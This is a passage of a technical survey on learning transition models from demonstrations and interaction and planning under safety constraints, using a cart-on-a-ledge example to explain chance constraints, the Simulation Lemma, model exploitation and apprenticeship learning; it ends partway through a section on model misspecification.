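# Learning how an environment responds to actions, from demonstrations and interaction, and planning safely with the learned model

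## What a transition model is and what a safety constraint demands

An agent that plans, such as a delivery robot or the controller of a chemical plant, needs a transition model to predict the consequences of its actions before it takes them. The model describes, exactly or probabilistically, the next state given the current state and the action. Engineers can sometimes write one down from physics or from the rules of a game, but often they don't know the parameter values and the model has to be learned from data. The data may include demonstrations, which record the states and actions of an expert such as a human operator or an existing controller, and interaction data, which the learning agent records while it acts. Researchers in automated planning, control theory and reinforcement learning all work on this problem, using different kinds of model and different terms. Safety makes the problem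 harder because a model learned from finite data is wrong in places, so a plan that is safe in the model may not be safe in the world.

### A cart and a ledge

Suppose a cart has to cross a ravine. A narrow ledge leads straight over in 20 steps, and on each step the cart has a small probability p of slipping off. A detour takes 60 steps and has no drop beside it.

The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here means the cart's position and whether it has fallen. The actions are to drive forward, back, left or right. The transition model, written P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. When the cart drives forward on the ledge, it reaches the next stretch of ledge with probability 1 − p and falls to the bottom of the ravine with probability p. A reward is a number that scores each step. In this example, the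 cart earns 100 points for arriving and loses 1 point for every step on the way. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and a planner is a procedure that uses the model to choose actions that reach a goal or earn reward. The horizon, H, is the number of steps a plan covers. It is 20 for the ledge alone and must be at least 60 for the planner to compare the two routes.

States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) adds the horizon and the distribution of starting states to the definition. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on the path that led there. The engineer has to choose a state that makes this true. If ice builds up on the wheels as the cart drives,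 the state has to include the amount of ice as well as the cart's position.

With p at 0.2%, the cart crosses the ledge 96% of the time and earns about 76 points on average, compared with 40 for the detour, so a planner that maximises average reward takes the ledge. It would still do so with p at 1%, where the average is about 64 points and 18% of carts end up in the ravine.

### Learning a model, copying an expert, and trial and error

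The simplest way to get a policy without a transition model is behaviour cloning. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other physical systems, describes it as fitting a policy to demonstrated pairs of observation and action. The fit maximizes the probability of the expert's actions under the policy. Fitting a transition model to the same recordings instead maximizes the probability of the next states, given the states and actions. From a driver who always takes the detour, the clone learns where to turn, while the transition model learns how far the cart moves when someone steers it.

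Cloning can work very well. *Physical AI* reports that learning from offline human demonstrations solved tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods in the comparison could not. Cloning's known weakness is drift. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, a small deviation takes the learner into states the expert rarely or never visited, where it is less accurate, so its next deviation is larger.

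Trial and error, the classical form of reinforcement learning, needs no expert. The agent acts, collects reward and adjusts its policy. If it does so without building a transition model, the method is called "model-free". Learning this way can take a lot of experience. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 OpenAI project that used the equivalent of 100 years of practice to train a robot hand to manipulate objects. If the cart learned this way on the ledge, it would sometimes fall off.

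A transition model is also attractive because it contains no goal. If the cart's destination changes, P(s′ | s, a) stays the same and the planner runs again with a new reward. Sobal and colleagues tested how much this helps. They trained six methods on reward-free recordings of a dot moving through two rooms connected by a door. One method learned a model and planned with it, one cloned actions for a given goal, and four were model-free. With three million good transitions, the planner did worst, at 80% success, compared with 86% for the clone and up to 100% for the model-free methods. When no recording passed through the door but every test required passing through it, the planner fell to 34% and the clone to 8%. Three of the model-free methods ended between 15% and 26%, while the fourth, HILP, which learns to move in any direction through an abstract map of the states, stayed at 100%.

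Sobal and colleagues also tested the methods on a new task, escaping a pursuer. They changed the sign of the planning cost without retraining anything, and the planner evaded the pursuer better than HILP did. The remaining methods could only go to a given place, so they could not attempt the task. In a separate set of mazes, only the planner coped reliably with new layouts when trained on as few as five. It was also about 100 times slower to run than the model-free methods. The tasks were simple navigation, with no randomness in the dynamics. Still, the results support the claim that a model is useful when the data are poor or the task changes, and much less useful when there are plenty of good recordings of the same task.

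Models and policies are not always clearly separate in practice. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that some systems use the model only during training, to generate imagined runs from which a policy learns. The policy can keep any biases in those runs, even if it never uses the model again.

### Rules, numbers and images

Transition models come in three broad families: action models, numerical models and world models. An action model is a set of rules that lists each action's preconditions and effects. For example, "drive forward" requires that the next cell is free, and afterwards the cart is in that cell and no longer in the old one. States are lists of true-or-false facts, which suits long plans made of large steps. Numerical models predict measured quantities such as position, speed or temperature. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics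 and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds, from a single matrix that maps one state to the next, through short equations that an algorithm assembles from candidate terms, to neural networks and Gaussian processes (a statistical method that gives an error bar with each prediction). Engineers can also build known physics, such as conservation of energy, into these models. World models start from camera images or other high-dimensional observations. A neural network usually compresses each observation into a latent state, a compact internal description, and a second network predicts how each action changes it. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) and *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) use the term "world model" more broadly, to include predictors of symbolic and physical states. The narrower sense, for learned models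 of high-dimensional observations, is more useful where the families need different safety measures.

The choice of family affects what a person can check. Anyone can read a rule and see that it leaves out the ice. Wang and colleagues warn that a latent state may compress information about a hazard, merge it with something else or make it hard to audit. A latent state could predict the cart's position very well and still have lost the information about the patch of ice that matters.

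### Three forms of safety constraint

A safety constraint is a condition that behaviour must meet whatever reward it earns. A violation is an event in the real environment that breaks this condition, regardless of what happened in the model. Wachi and colleagues list seven ways researchers write such conditions; three forms cover most cases.

The strictest is a hard constraint: never enter a failure set F, which for the cart is the bottom of the ravine.

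P(sₜ ∉ F for every t ≤ H) = 1

Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many real requirements are of this kind. A car must not collide, and a robot holding a glass may release it only over a stable surface. Each condition applies at every step, and a good average does not make up for a single violation. For the cart, a hard constraint rules out the ledge whenever p is above zero, however small. The ledge is not in F, so a cart standing on it has not failed. But *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) points out that some states "may appear to be safe" and yet lead to unsafe ones with some probability. The ledge is one of these, and a planner has to avoid them too. However, the planner needs to know only which transitions are possible, not how probable they are. Almost anything is possible to some tiny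 degree, including a burst tyre on the detour, and if the model includes all such possibilities, there may be no acceptable policy left.

A chance constraint accepts some risk and puts a limit δ on it:

P(sₜ ∈ F for some t ≤ H) ≤ δ

Suppose the cart's risk of falling must stay below 5% over the whole run. The probability of falling somewhere on the ledge is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰, which is below 5% if p is below about 0.256%, or one slip in 390 steps. At p = 0.2% the risk is 3.9% and the cart may cross. At p = 0.3% it is 5.8% and the cart must go round, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in the estimate of p can change whether the cart may cross. If the 5% limit applied to each step separately, it would allow a crossing that fails 64% of the time.

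Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) argue in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* that a designer who replaces the constraint with a large penalty for falling does not know how much risk remains. With a penalty of 500 points and p at 0.3%, for example, the ledge still earns about 46 points on average against 40 for the detour, so the planner sends the cart across the ledge at a 5.8% risk of falling. A penalty of 600 would make it choose the detour. Neither penalty has any visible connection to the 5% limit, and the right penalty changes with p, the length of the detour and the points for arriving.

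The third form is a budget d for the expected total cost, where c(s, a) is a cost that the designer attaches to each state and action:

E[ Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

E stands for the average over many runs. An MDP with such budgets is called a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. The standard reference is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), written with problems like limiting delay while maximising throughput in mind. Roughly half of the algorithms in Wachi and colleagues' catalogue address this form. One reason is that it is convenient to work with. Costs add up over time just as rewards do, and if the transition probabilities are known and the set of states is finite, the problem becomes a linear program, which computers solve routinely.

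Each form of constraint allows some routes that another forbids. Suppose the cart has a repair budget of 5 per crossing. On a low ledge, it falls 20% of the time and each fall costs 10, so the expected cost is 2. The budget allows this route, but the 5% chance constraint forbids it. On a high ledge, it falls 4% of the time and each fall costs 1,000, so the expected cost is 40. The chance constraint allows this route, but the budget forbids it. The detour satisfies any hard constraint about the ravine, but if the budget is instead 50 units of battery charge and each step uses one unit, the detour fails because it takes more than 50 steps.

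Geibel and Wysotzki show that if each fall costs exactly 1 and ends the run, the expected total cost equals the probability of failure, provided that later costs count in full. A budget of 0.05 is then the same condition as a 5% limit on the probability of failure. If the run continues after a fall and every step in the failure set counts, the two can differ. For example, a cart that slips on the fifth of 20 steps and lies in the ravine until the end counts 16 times. Wachi and colleagues prove that the expected count is never below the probability of failure. Keeping the expected count under 0.05 is therefore safe, but it may reject policies that meet the 5% limit. Ono, Pavone and colleagues developed the method in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* because a joint chance constraint of this kind is not a sum of costs, and older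 constrained methods could handle only sums.

An average also doesn't show how the cost is spread across runs. An expected repair bill of 4 may mean 4 on every crossing or 4,000 on one crossing in a thousand. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) therefore requires a run's total cost to stay within d with probability at least 1 − δ. This is harder to plan for, because the best action can depend on the cost the run has already accumulated. For example, a cart with little battery left should perhaps act differently from a fully charged cart in the same place. The usual remedy is to include the remaining budget in the state.

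### Two kinds of uncertainty

So far we have taken p as given, but in a learned model p is an estimate. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself. For example, the same push on the accelerator does not bring a car to exactly the same speed each time. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data. If the car's mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg, a better scale will narrow the range.

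The cart example involves both kinds of uncertainty. Whether the cart slips on the next step is aleatoric, so no amount of data will predict it. Uncertainty about the slip probability p is epistemic and shrinks with more crossings, although slips are so rare that it takes many crossings to estimate p precisely. Badings and colleagues describe this mixture as epistemic uncertainty about the aleatoric uncertainty, and learned probabilistic models normally have it.

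The distinction affects what to do next. Suppose two ledges both have a best estimate of p = 0.3%. For the first, the estimate comes from thousands of crossings, so the 5.8% risk is a property of the ledge itself, and the cart should take the detour. For the second, the data fit any p from 0.1% to 1%, which puts the risk of a crossing anywhere between 2% and 18%, and more data could show that the ledge is acceptable. The two kinds of uncertainty also have different effects over many runs. Random slips make some carts fall while most get through, but an error in the estimate of p affects every cart in the fleet at once.

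A model that outputs a single probability does not separate the environment's randomness from uncertainty due to limited data. To separate them, *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) trains several neural networks. Each network predicts a distribution over next states, which represents the randomness, and disagreement between the networks indicates where data are scarce. World models often use this disagreement too, measured between predicted latent states. *Biased Dreams* (2026) notes that researchers typically take agreement between these predictions as evidence that the model matches the real environment. It shows only that the networks agree about the latent states.

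## How errors in the model lead to broken constraints

For a plan to be safe, the transition model only has to be accurate for the states and actions that the plan reaches. The accuracy needed depends on the planning horizon and on how close the plan comes to a constraint limit. This is hard to achieve because a planner that searches for the plan with the best predicted outcome tends to choose states and actions for which the model is too optimistic.

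### How accurate, and where

The basic result is the Simulation Lemma. It compares the real environment, M, with a model, M̂, that differs from it only in the transition probabilities. In the form given by Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, it holds for any policy π:

|U_M(π) − U_M̂(π)| ≤ H²εR_max + ηHR_max

U_M(π) is the average total reward that the policy π earns in the environment, and U_M̂(π) is the average total in the model. H is the horizon, and the reward for each step lies between 0 and R_max. The terms ε and η describe the model's quality. For every state-action pair in a set that the model describes well, the variational distance between the true and predicted next-state probabilities is at most ε. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, which equals the largest difference between the true and predicted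 probabilities of any event on the next step. η is an upper bound on the probability that the policy, running in the real environment, leaves the set before the horizon.

The lemma can be proved by comparing a run of the policy in the environment with a run in the model, both from the same starting state, with the random draws matched so that the two runs agree as often as possible. While the runs are in the same state and inside the well-modelled set, they move to different next states with probability at most ε at each step. The probability that they have diverged by step t is therefore at most tε, plus η for runs that leave the set. They earn the same reward until they diverge, and each step after that adds at most R_max to the difference. Summing tε over H steps gives ½H(H + 1)ε, which is at most H²ε, and summing η gives ηH. The horizon is squared because a longer run has more steps at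 which an error can occur and more steps left on which an early error can affect the reward.

Pairs outside the set affect the estimate only through η. If the cart never drives on the far side of the valley, the model can be very inaccurate there without affecting the estimate. The argument also works if η is the probability of leaving the set in the model rather than in the real environment. This definition is more useful to a planner, which can simulate its plan in the model but can't simulate the real environment. The planner still needs to know which pairs the model describes well.

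The lemma applies to one policy at a time. Recordings of a driver who always takes the detour may give an accurate estimate for the detour and a useless one for the ledge, but the planner compares the two. Abbeel and Ng also use the lemma in reverse. If the model overestimates a policy's value by Δ, then with probability at least Δ/(2HR_max) the policy reaches a state-action pair where the model's error exceeds Δ/(2H²R_max). A run that does worse than the model predicted is therefore likely to pass through places where the model needs more data.

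### From total reward to the risk of failure

For a chance constraint, the side-by-side argument gives a simpler bound. The two runs can differ in whether they ever fail only if they part before the horizon. If the model is within ε for every pair that the policy reaches, so that η is zero, then

|P_M(failure within H steps) − P_M̂(failure within H steps)| ≤ Hε

There is only one factor of H because a run either fails or does not, whereas lost reward keeps adding up.

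Suppose the cart on the 20-step ledge has a true slip probability of 1% per step, but the data contained few slips and the learned rate is 0.2%. The model predicts a 3.9% risk of falling. This is under the 5% limit, so the plan passes, and the cart crosses with a real risk of 18.2%. Each step has two outcomes, so ε is the difference between the slip rates, 0.8 percentage points, and the bound Hε is 16 points. The actual gap between the predicted and real risks is 14.3 points, which is close to the bound. The reward bound is looser here. If the cart earned 1 point for every step on which it was still upright, the model would overestimate the total by about 1.6 points, while H²εR_max is 3.2.

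The predicted risk of 3.92% is 1.08 points below the 5% limit, so the bound guarantees safety over 20 steps only if ε is at most 1.08/20, or 0.054 points. The exact figure is 0.056, because the risk reaches 5% at a slip rate of 0.256%. The model's error of 0.8 points is far larger, yet the model would score well on most tests of predictive accuracy because its probabilities are within one percentage point of the true ones on every step. If the run were 1,000 steps long, the same 1.08-point margin would allow an error of only about 0.001 points per step.

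No positive ε, however small, is enough by itself to guarantee a hard constraint, because when the model predicts zero risk, the bound shows only that the real risk is at most Hε. A guarantee requires knowing which transitions are possible, and a model based only on event counts may well assign zero probability to a possible transition that is absent from its data.

### Errors that grow along a prediction

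Numerical models predict quantities such as position, so their errors are distances. Let e be the largest error in one step, starting from the correct state. From the second step on, the model also starts from a slightly wrong state, and the dynamics can enlarge this mistake. The growth factor L is the most by which one step can stretch the distance between two nearby states. The error after n steps is then at most

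e(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = e(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

With e = 0.02 m and L = 1.1, the bound is 0.32 m after 10 steps and 1.15 m after 20, and it stays within a cart's half-metre clearance for 13 steps. If L is 1, the errors add up to 0.2 m after 10 steps and 0.4 m after 20. If L is 0.9, the dynamics pull nearby states together and the error never exceeds 0.2 m. These figures are worst cases, and real errors often partly cancel. A controller that measures its position and replans also stops the error from building up during execution, but the planner must still judge each plan by a prediction several steps long.

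In a world model, the latent state can drift in less visible ways. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) measured how well a small classifier could detect obstacles from the latent state in a driving simulator. On states computed from real observations, the classifier's AUC was 0.85, meaning it ranked a random state with an obstacle above a random state without one 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After 15 imagined steps, the AUC was 0.71, and the gap between the average outputs for the two kinds of state had shrunk by 57%. The planner avoided none of the obstacles. The fading information may not be the only reason, but a planner cannot steer around an obstacle that is missing from its predictions.

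The part of the system that scores a plan can fail for a related reason. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) tests a planning cost that was learned from pairs of real video frames but that the planner applied to imagined states. With a world model whose one-step error was 0.410, the cost's average error rose from 10.4 frames on real states to 18.0 on imagined ones, an increase of 74%. With a model whose one-step error was 0.116, the increase was only 3%, so the problem would have been easy to miss in tests of that model alone. Training the cost on both real and imagined states reduced the 74% increase to 11%.

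Longer predictions can improve planning even though they add error. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner received only the first observation and then planned from its own predicted states. It succeeded in 23% of episodes when it planned five steps ahead and in 36% when it planned thirty steps ahead. Short predictions also limit safety checks, since a five-step prediction cannot reveal a collision ten steps away.

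### Why planners end up with over-optimistic plans

The errors so far have had no particular direction, but choosing the plan that looks safest favors errors that understate risk. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that each carry a real risk of 5%. Its estimates are right on average, but their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The plan that looks safest will appear to carry a risk of about 1.2%, because the planner has picked the estimate that fell furthest below the true value. The lowest estimate would be about 2.7% with 10 plans and about 0.1% with 1,000, so comparing more plans makes the result more misleading.

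The same thing happens with a fixed limit. If the limit were 2%, none of the 100 plans would be acceptable, but there would be about a 90% chance that at least one appeared to be. Overestimating a plan's risk is less dangerous than underestimating it, because the planner drops the plan and perhaps loses some reward, rather than keeping a plan that is riskier than it appears.

Researchers call this model exploitation. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, define it through C, the amount by which the real return, or total reward, can fall short of the return in the model. In the bound they use, C depends on the worst error in the part of the model that the agent uses, summed twice over the horizon. Without discounting, this double sum grows with the square of the horizon, like the first term of the Simulation Lemma. The worst error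 matters, rather than the average, because an optimiser may choose actions that lead to where the model is most wrong. They conclude that one remedy is to shorten the horizon, which makes decisions short-sighted, and another is to keep to the parts of the model with small errors.

In practice, similar plans share errors, so 100 plans amount to fewer than 100 independent draws. On the other hand, a planner that follows gradients through a neural network can move steadily towards an error instead of hitting it by chance, and it moves away from the training data as it does so. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) notes that a model can be accurate over one step on recorded data and still accumulate errors in the states the planner leads it to.

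### What experiments have found

Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, tested how far safety in a learned model carries over to the environment. In the Safety-Gymnasium task PointGoal1, a simulated robot had to reach a series of goals without entering any of eight hazard zones. Younger trained the world model on about 880,000 recorded steps, with no further interaction. A second network estimated the distance to the nearest violation. At every step, the planner made a ten-step plan, improved it by solving a series of simpler approximate problems, and carried out the first action. The constraint stopped the predicted distance, less any chosen margin, from shrinking by more than 5% a step. Younger counted a plan as certified if the optimisation had converged and all ten predicted steps met the constraint.

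With no margin, the planner certified 97% of its steps, yet 17 of the 30 episodes (57%) ended in a violation. With a margin of 0.5 m, the violation rate fell to 7%. Thirty episodes is a small sample, and the 95% interval around the 57% runs from about 39% to 73%, but even 39% is far from safe. Violations can be this common when most steps are certified because an episode could last 1,000 steps, and a risk of about 0.08% per step would then produce a violation in 57% of runs. Without a margin, a plan may pass so close to a hazard that an ordinary small error takes the robot into it. The planner could also have favored plans that looked safe only because of errors in the model.

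Another of Younger's findings limits how far exploitation can explain the violations. At margins of 0.1 m or more, between 93% and 98% of violations followed a plan that had failed the constraint in the model. Violations came within ten steps of a passing plan on 0.04% of steps, and within ten steps of a failing plan on 3%. In most of these cases, the model had predicted the danger, but the planner had found no better plan and had no fallback. The model overestimated the return for every planner tested, but its predictions of hazards were mostly good.

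The search procedure also affects how often constraints are broken. Across two tasks and four margins, with the same world models and constraints, Younger's planner violated the constraint in 21% of episodes when it started from a plan found by random sampling and in 58% when it started from its own previous plan. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) offers a way to separate model error from search error. It defines model error as the lowest failure rate that any planner could reach using only the model's scores and a fixed computing budget. The rest of the failure rate is search error. A planner can add to search error by missing a good plan, or by using the model where it had no training data and returning a plan that the model scores too highly. Under this definition, exploitation is partly search error, and a better search might reduce it without any change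 to the model.

Average prediction error is a poor guide to how model errors affect planning. In *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), two models differed by a factor of 8.15 in mean squared error, but planning with them gave statistically indistinguishable results. For one model, increasing the training set from 25 to 400 episodes cut the error by a factor of 3.4 but left the reward unchanged. The improvements were apparently in predictions that didn't affect the plans.

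*Events, Not Pixels* (2026) identifies which steps in an imagined run cause the error in its return. It paired imagined runs on 26 Atari games with real runs that followed the same actions from the same starting point. A fixed detector read the rewards and game endings from consecutive frames, so replacing one imagined pair of frames with the real pair showed how much that step had contributed to the error. The errors were concentrated at the few transitions that brought a reward or ended the game. For example, a model can draw a whole rally convincingly but get the score wrong because it missed one contact between ball and paddle.

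Constraint violations are usually rare, and a model trained for reward may not learn to represent them. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but require different actions to keep the agent safe. Some world models also predict a safe continuation after a failure, which hides the violation.

### When the constraint itself comes from demonstrations

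In all these cases, the designer knew the constraint, but the model's dynamics were wrong. Sometimes nobody has written the constraint down, and the designer tries to infer it from safe demonstrations. An error in the modeled dynamics can then put the inferred constraint in the wrong place.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) assume in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* that the expert does each task safely and at the lowest possible cost. Any lower-cost way of doing it must break a constraint, or the expert would have used it. If a driver takes the cart round the 60-step detour although the dynamics allow a crossing in 20 steps, some state on the short route must be forbidden. The method samples many lower-cost trajectories that respect the known dynamics and control limits. It then divides the space into cells and looks for a way to label them safe or unsafe so that every cell on a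 demonstration is safe and every sampled trajectory contains at least one unsafe cell.

One example is a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped forbidden region, which gives 2²⁵ possible unsafe sets, or about 34 million. Four demonstrations alone reduce this to 256, and adding the trajectories that score better on the task objective than the demonstrations leaves 3. More demonstrations would not separate the last three, because no task on this grid has a better-scoring route through just one of the two cells still in doubt. In discrete time, the method can also prove states unsafe only if they are within one step of the forbidden region's edge.

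The discussion so far assumes that the dynamics are known. If they come from a faulty model, the inferred constraints can be wrong. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the cart can climb a steep bank. The driver went round the bank because the cart could not climb it, but the method would infer that the bank was forbidden, making the robot too cautious. Missing a real constraint is worse. If the model wrongly predicts that the ledge is slower than the detour, the driver's choice of the detour provides no evidence that the ledge is forbidden. The ledge stays unmarked, and a planner that later gets a better model may send the cart over it. An error in position can do both kinds of harm, because the method may mark the cell next to the dangerous one as forbidden and leave the dangerous one open.

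Many constraints can explain the same behaviour, even when the dynamics are known exactly. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) therefore computes the whole set of constraints consistent with the data and plans for a chosen probability of safety across that set. The method uses the equations that hold at a locally optimal solution, which imply that if the expert could have lowered the cost by moving slightly to one side, some constraint must have prevented it. The method attributes to the unknown constraint whatever the known dynamics do not account for, so an error in the dynamics would change what it attributes to that constraint.

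*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) replaces the sampling of trajectories with reinforcement learning. Its procedure finds a policy that earns high reward under the current guess at the constraint, changes the guess to penalise what this policy does and the expert does not, and repeats. With a single task, it often learns a constraint that forbids everything the expert happened not to do. In a simulated maze, demonstrations of one task led it to infer walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. With demonstrations of all ten, it roughly recovered the real walls.

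The method assumes that the dynamics are the same in every task and that a solver can find the high-reward policies. If the solver works in a learned model, a shortcut that exists only in the model will look like something the expert chose to avoid, so the solver's exploitation of model errors affects the learned constraint before anyone plans with it.

Other methods avoid all or most of the inference. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, which never produces an explicit constraint. A classifier estimates whether a state resembles those in the demonstrations. In unfamiliar states, the method penalizes the learner and caps the estimated value of its actions at the value of a demonstrated action. Papadopoulos and Vouros trained it on 40 human demonstrations for each of four Safety-Gymnasium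 tasks, together with the learner's own runs. Cost in the table is the average safety cost per episode; the human demonstrator's cost was zero throughout.

| Task | Cost, unconstrained learner | Cost, SafeQIL | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 49.2 | 34.2 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| PointCircle2 | 392.2 | 29.3 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| CarButton1 | 299.3 | 70.1 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| CarPush2 | 245.4 | 57.2 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

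The reductions in cost range from 30% to over 90%, but the learner still performs far worse than the human, and its reward on the two car tasks was negative. On PointGoal1, two of the rival methods that infer constraints had average costs of about 63, which were higher than the unconstrained learner's. SafeQIL needs no transition model, so errors in such a model cannot affect it. However, it has to learn by acting in the environment, and similarity to a demonstration is only a rough proxy for safety.

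CoCoRL, introduced by Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, is more cautious. It represents each demonstrated policy by its average features, such as speed or distance from other cars, and accepts any new policy whose averages are a weighted mixture of the demonstrated ones. If the constraints limit expected costs that are linear in these features, every such mixture is safe. The proof doesn't require knowing the expert's rewards or the dynamics. Kim and colleagues object that a learner restricted to such mixtures can only replay what the experts did and may perform badly on a new task. However, Lindner and colleagues show that no larger set would be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. Planning a new task with CoCoRL still requires a transition model, because the planner has to predict the average features of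 a policy that nobody has demonstrated. If that prediction is wrong, the policy can fall outside the safe set even though the set itself is correct.

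## Collecting data from demonstrations and from the agent's own runs

The model has to be accurate in the situations the plan leads to, but an engineer can't know which situations those are without a model to plan with. The usual solution is to alternate between collecting data and fitting the model. An expert first demonstrates the task. The engineer then fits a model and plans with it, the agent runs the plan, and the engineer uses the new recordings to fit the next model. Two papers, from 2005 and 2012, give conditions under which this loop succeeds. Researchers now run it with far larger models, and much recent work on data concerns what demonstrations leave out.

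### Learning from a teacher without deliberate exploration

In the early 2000s, the leading algorithms with guarantees for unknown environments explored on purpose. One of them, Kearns and Singh's E³, steers the system towards state-action pairs where the model is poor, until the model is accurate wherever the agent can go. Abbeel and Ng objected that exploring this way would crash an autonomous helicopter and might make a chemical plant explode. They had already lost a helicopter when a human pilot, exploring the limits of its flight, moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges. This overstrained the rotor head, which disintegrated in mid-air.

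Their own algorithm starts from a teacher and never explores on purpose:

1. The teacher performs the task N_T times. Record every state and action, and average the total reward.
2. Fit a transition model to all the recordings so far. If there are finitely many states, count how often each next state followed each state-action pair. For continuous states, Abbeel and Ng use a form of linear regression.
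3. Find a policy that is close to optimal in this model.
4. Run the policy k₁ times in the real environment and average its total reward.
5. If this average is no more than α/2 below the teacher's, stop. Otherwise, add the new recordings to the data and go back to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's expected total reward is at least the teacher's minus α, where α is the shortfall the engineer will accept. The number of rounds grows at most polynomially with 1/α, 1/δ, the horizon, the largest reward and the size of the problem. N_T and k₁ must be large enough, but they too need to grow only polynomially.

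The argument that exploration is unnecessary goes as follows. After enough demonstrations, the model describes the pairs that the teacher often visits, so by the Simulation Lemma it gives an accurate estimate of the teacher's total. Suppose the policy from step 3 does clearly worse than the teacher in the real environment. The planner could have chosen the teacher's policy, so the chosen policy must do about as well or better in the model. The model has therefore overestimated the chosen policy, by at least α/8 once all the tolerances are counted. The lemma then implies that running this policy has a real chance of producing data about a pair that the model describes badly. Each pair needs only a limited number of visits before the model describes it well, so the loop can produce only a limited number of such policies before it stops.

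The model must also stay accurate for the teacher's policy as recordings of other policies accumulate. This is easy in the finite case because each state-action pair has its own counts. In the linear case, every recording affects the same coefficients, but Abbeel and Ng show that enough teacher data protects the estimate even if an adversary picks all the later states and actions. A few good demonstrations among many bad ones are enough, because the proof only requires an initial model that is accurate for at least one good policy.

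The theorem concerns average reward and does not guarantee that any safety constraint holds, either during the runs or afterwards. Suppose the teacher always drives the cart round the detour, and the model, which has no data from the ledge, predicts that the cart never slips there. The planner then chooses the ledge. At a true slip rate of 1%, the ledge still gives a higher average reward than the detour, so with enough trial runs the policy passes the test in step 5 and the loop stops, although 18% of carts fall. If the ledge were worse than the detour, the loop would detect this only after carts had fallen, and the proof itself relies on runs that go worse than predicted.

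Abbeel and Ng argued from experience that policies that try to do the task well tend to be safer than policies that try to explore. None of the many dozens of policies they flew had deliberately jerked the helicopter about as the pilot did. This evidence is useful, but it comes from one machine and doesn't put an upper limit on the risk of the next flight.

### Asking for demonstrations along the way

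In Abbeel and Ng's method, the teacher gives every demonstration at the start. *Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes* (Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2010) lets the teacher wait until the agent has tried an episode, then demonstrate from the same starting state if the teacher knows a better way. The model can then make pessimistic predictions where it lacks data, because the teacher will supply the missing examples.

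Their example is a combination lock with n two-way switches. An agent working alone may need up to 2ⁿ attempts, since each failed attempt rules out only one setting, but a single demonstration shows the right one. Their proof extends the earlier argument. In each episode, the agent probably reaches a badly modelled pair, or does nearly as well as the teacher, or receives a demonstration that probably contains a badly modelled pair. If the learner can make only polynomially many mistakes before its model is right, it needs only polynomially many demonstrations.

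In practice, the agents needed little data. In a simulated task with three blocks, one demonstration from an optimal teacher was enough for the agent to learn when each action works and which unreliable actions to avoid. A Lego robot doing a taxi task needed 5 demonstrations and 159 steps when the researchers told it how walls affect movement, and 10 demonstrations and 516 steps when it had to learn this as well.

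Pessimism is attractive for safety because an agent that assumes an untried action will fail has no reason to try it. But when Walsh and colleagues' agent finds no plan that it expects to work, it may ask the teacher for help by acting at random until the episode ends. A machine that can do damage needs a way to ask for help without acting at random.

Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, reduce the number of demonstrations further. Before each episode, the agent reports the total reward it expects, and the teacher steps in only if this is clearly below what the teacher would earn. In all but two of 30 trials on a blocks task, the agent used one demonstration to learn the preconditions and then learned the probabilities by itself. An over-confident agent gets no demonstration and has to learn from its mistakes. This is reasonable under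 their assumption that saving a demonstration matters far more than avoiding a bad step by the agent. When a bad step can wreck the machine, an unusually high expected reward is a reason for the teacher to inspect the plan before the agent runs it.

### When no available model is exactly right

Abbeel and Ng's proof assumes that the true system is one of the models the fitting procedure can produce. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, drop this assumption. A linear model of a helicopter, for example, is always somewhat wrong, however much data it is fitted to. Because it can't be accurate everywhere, it will be most accurate where most of the data are.

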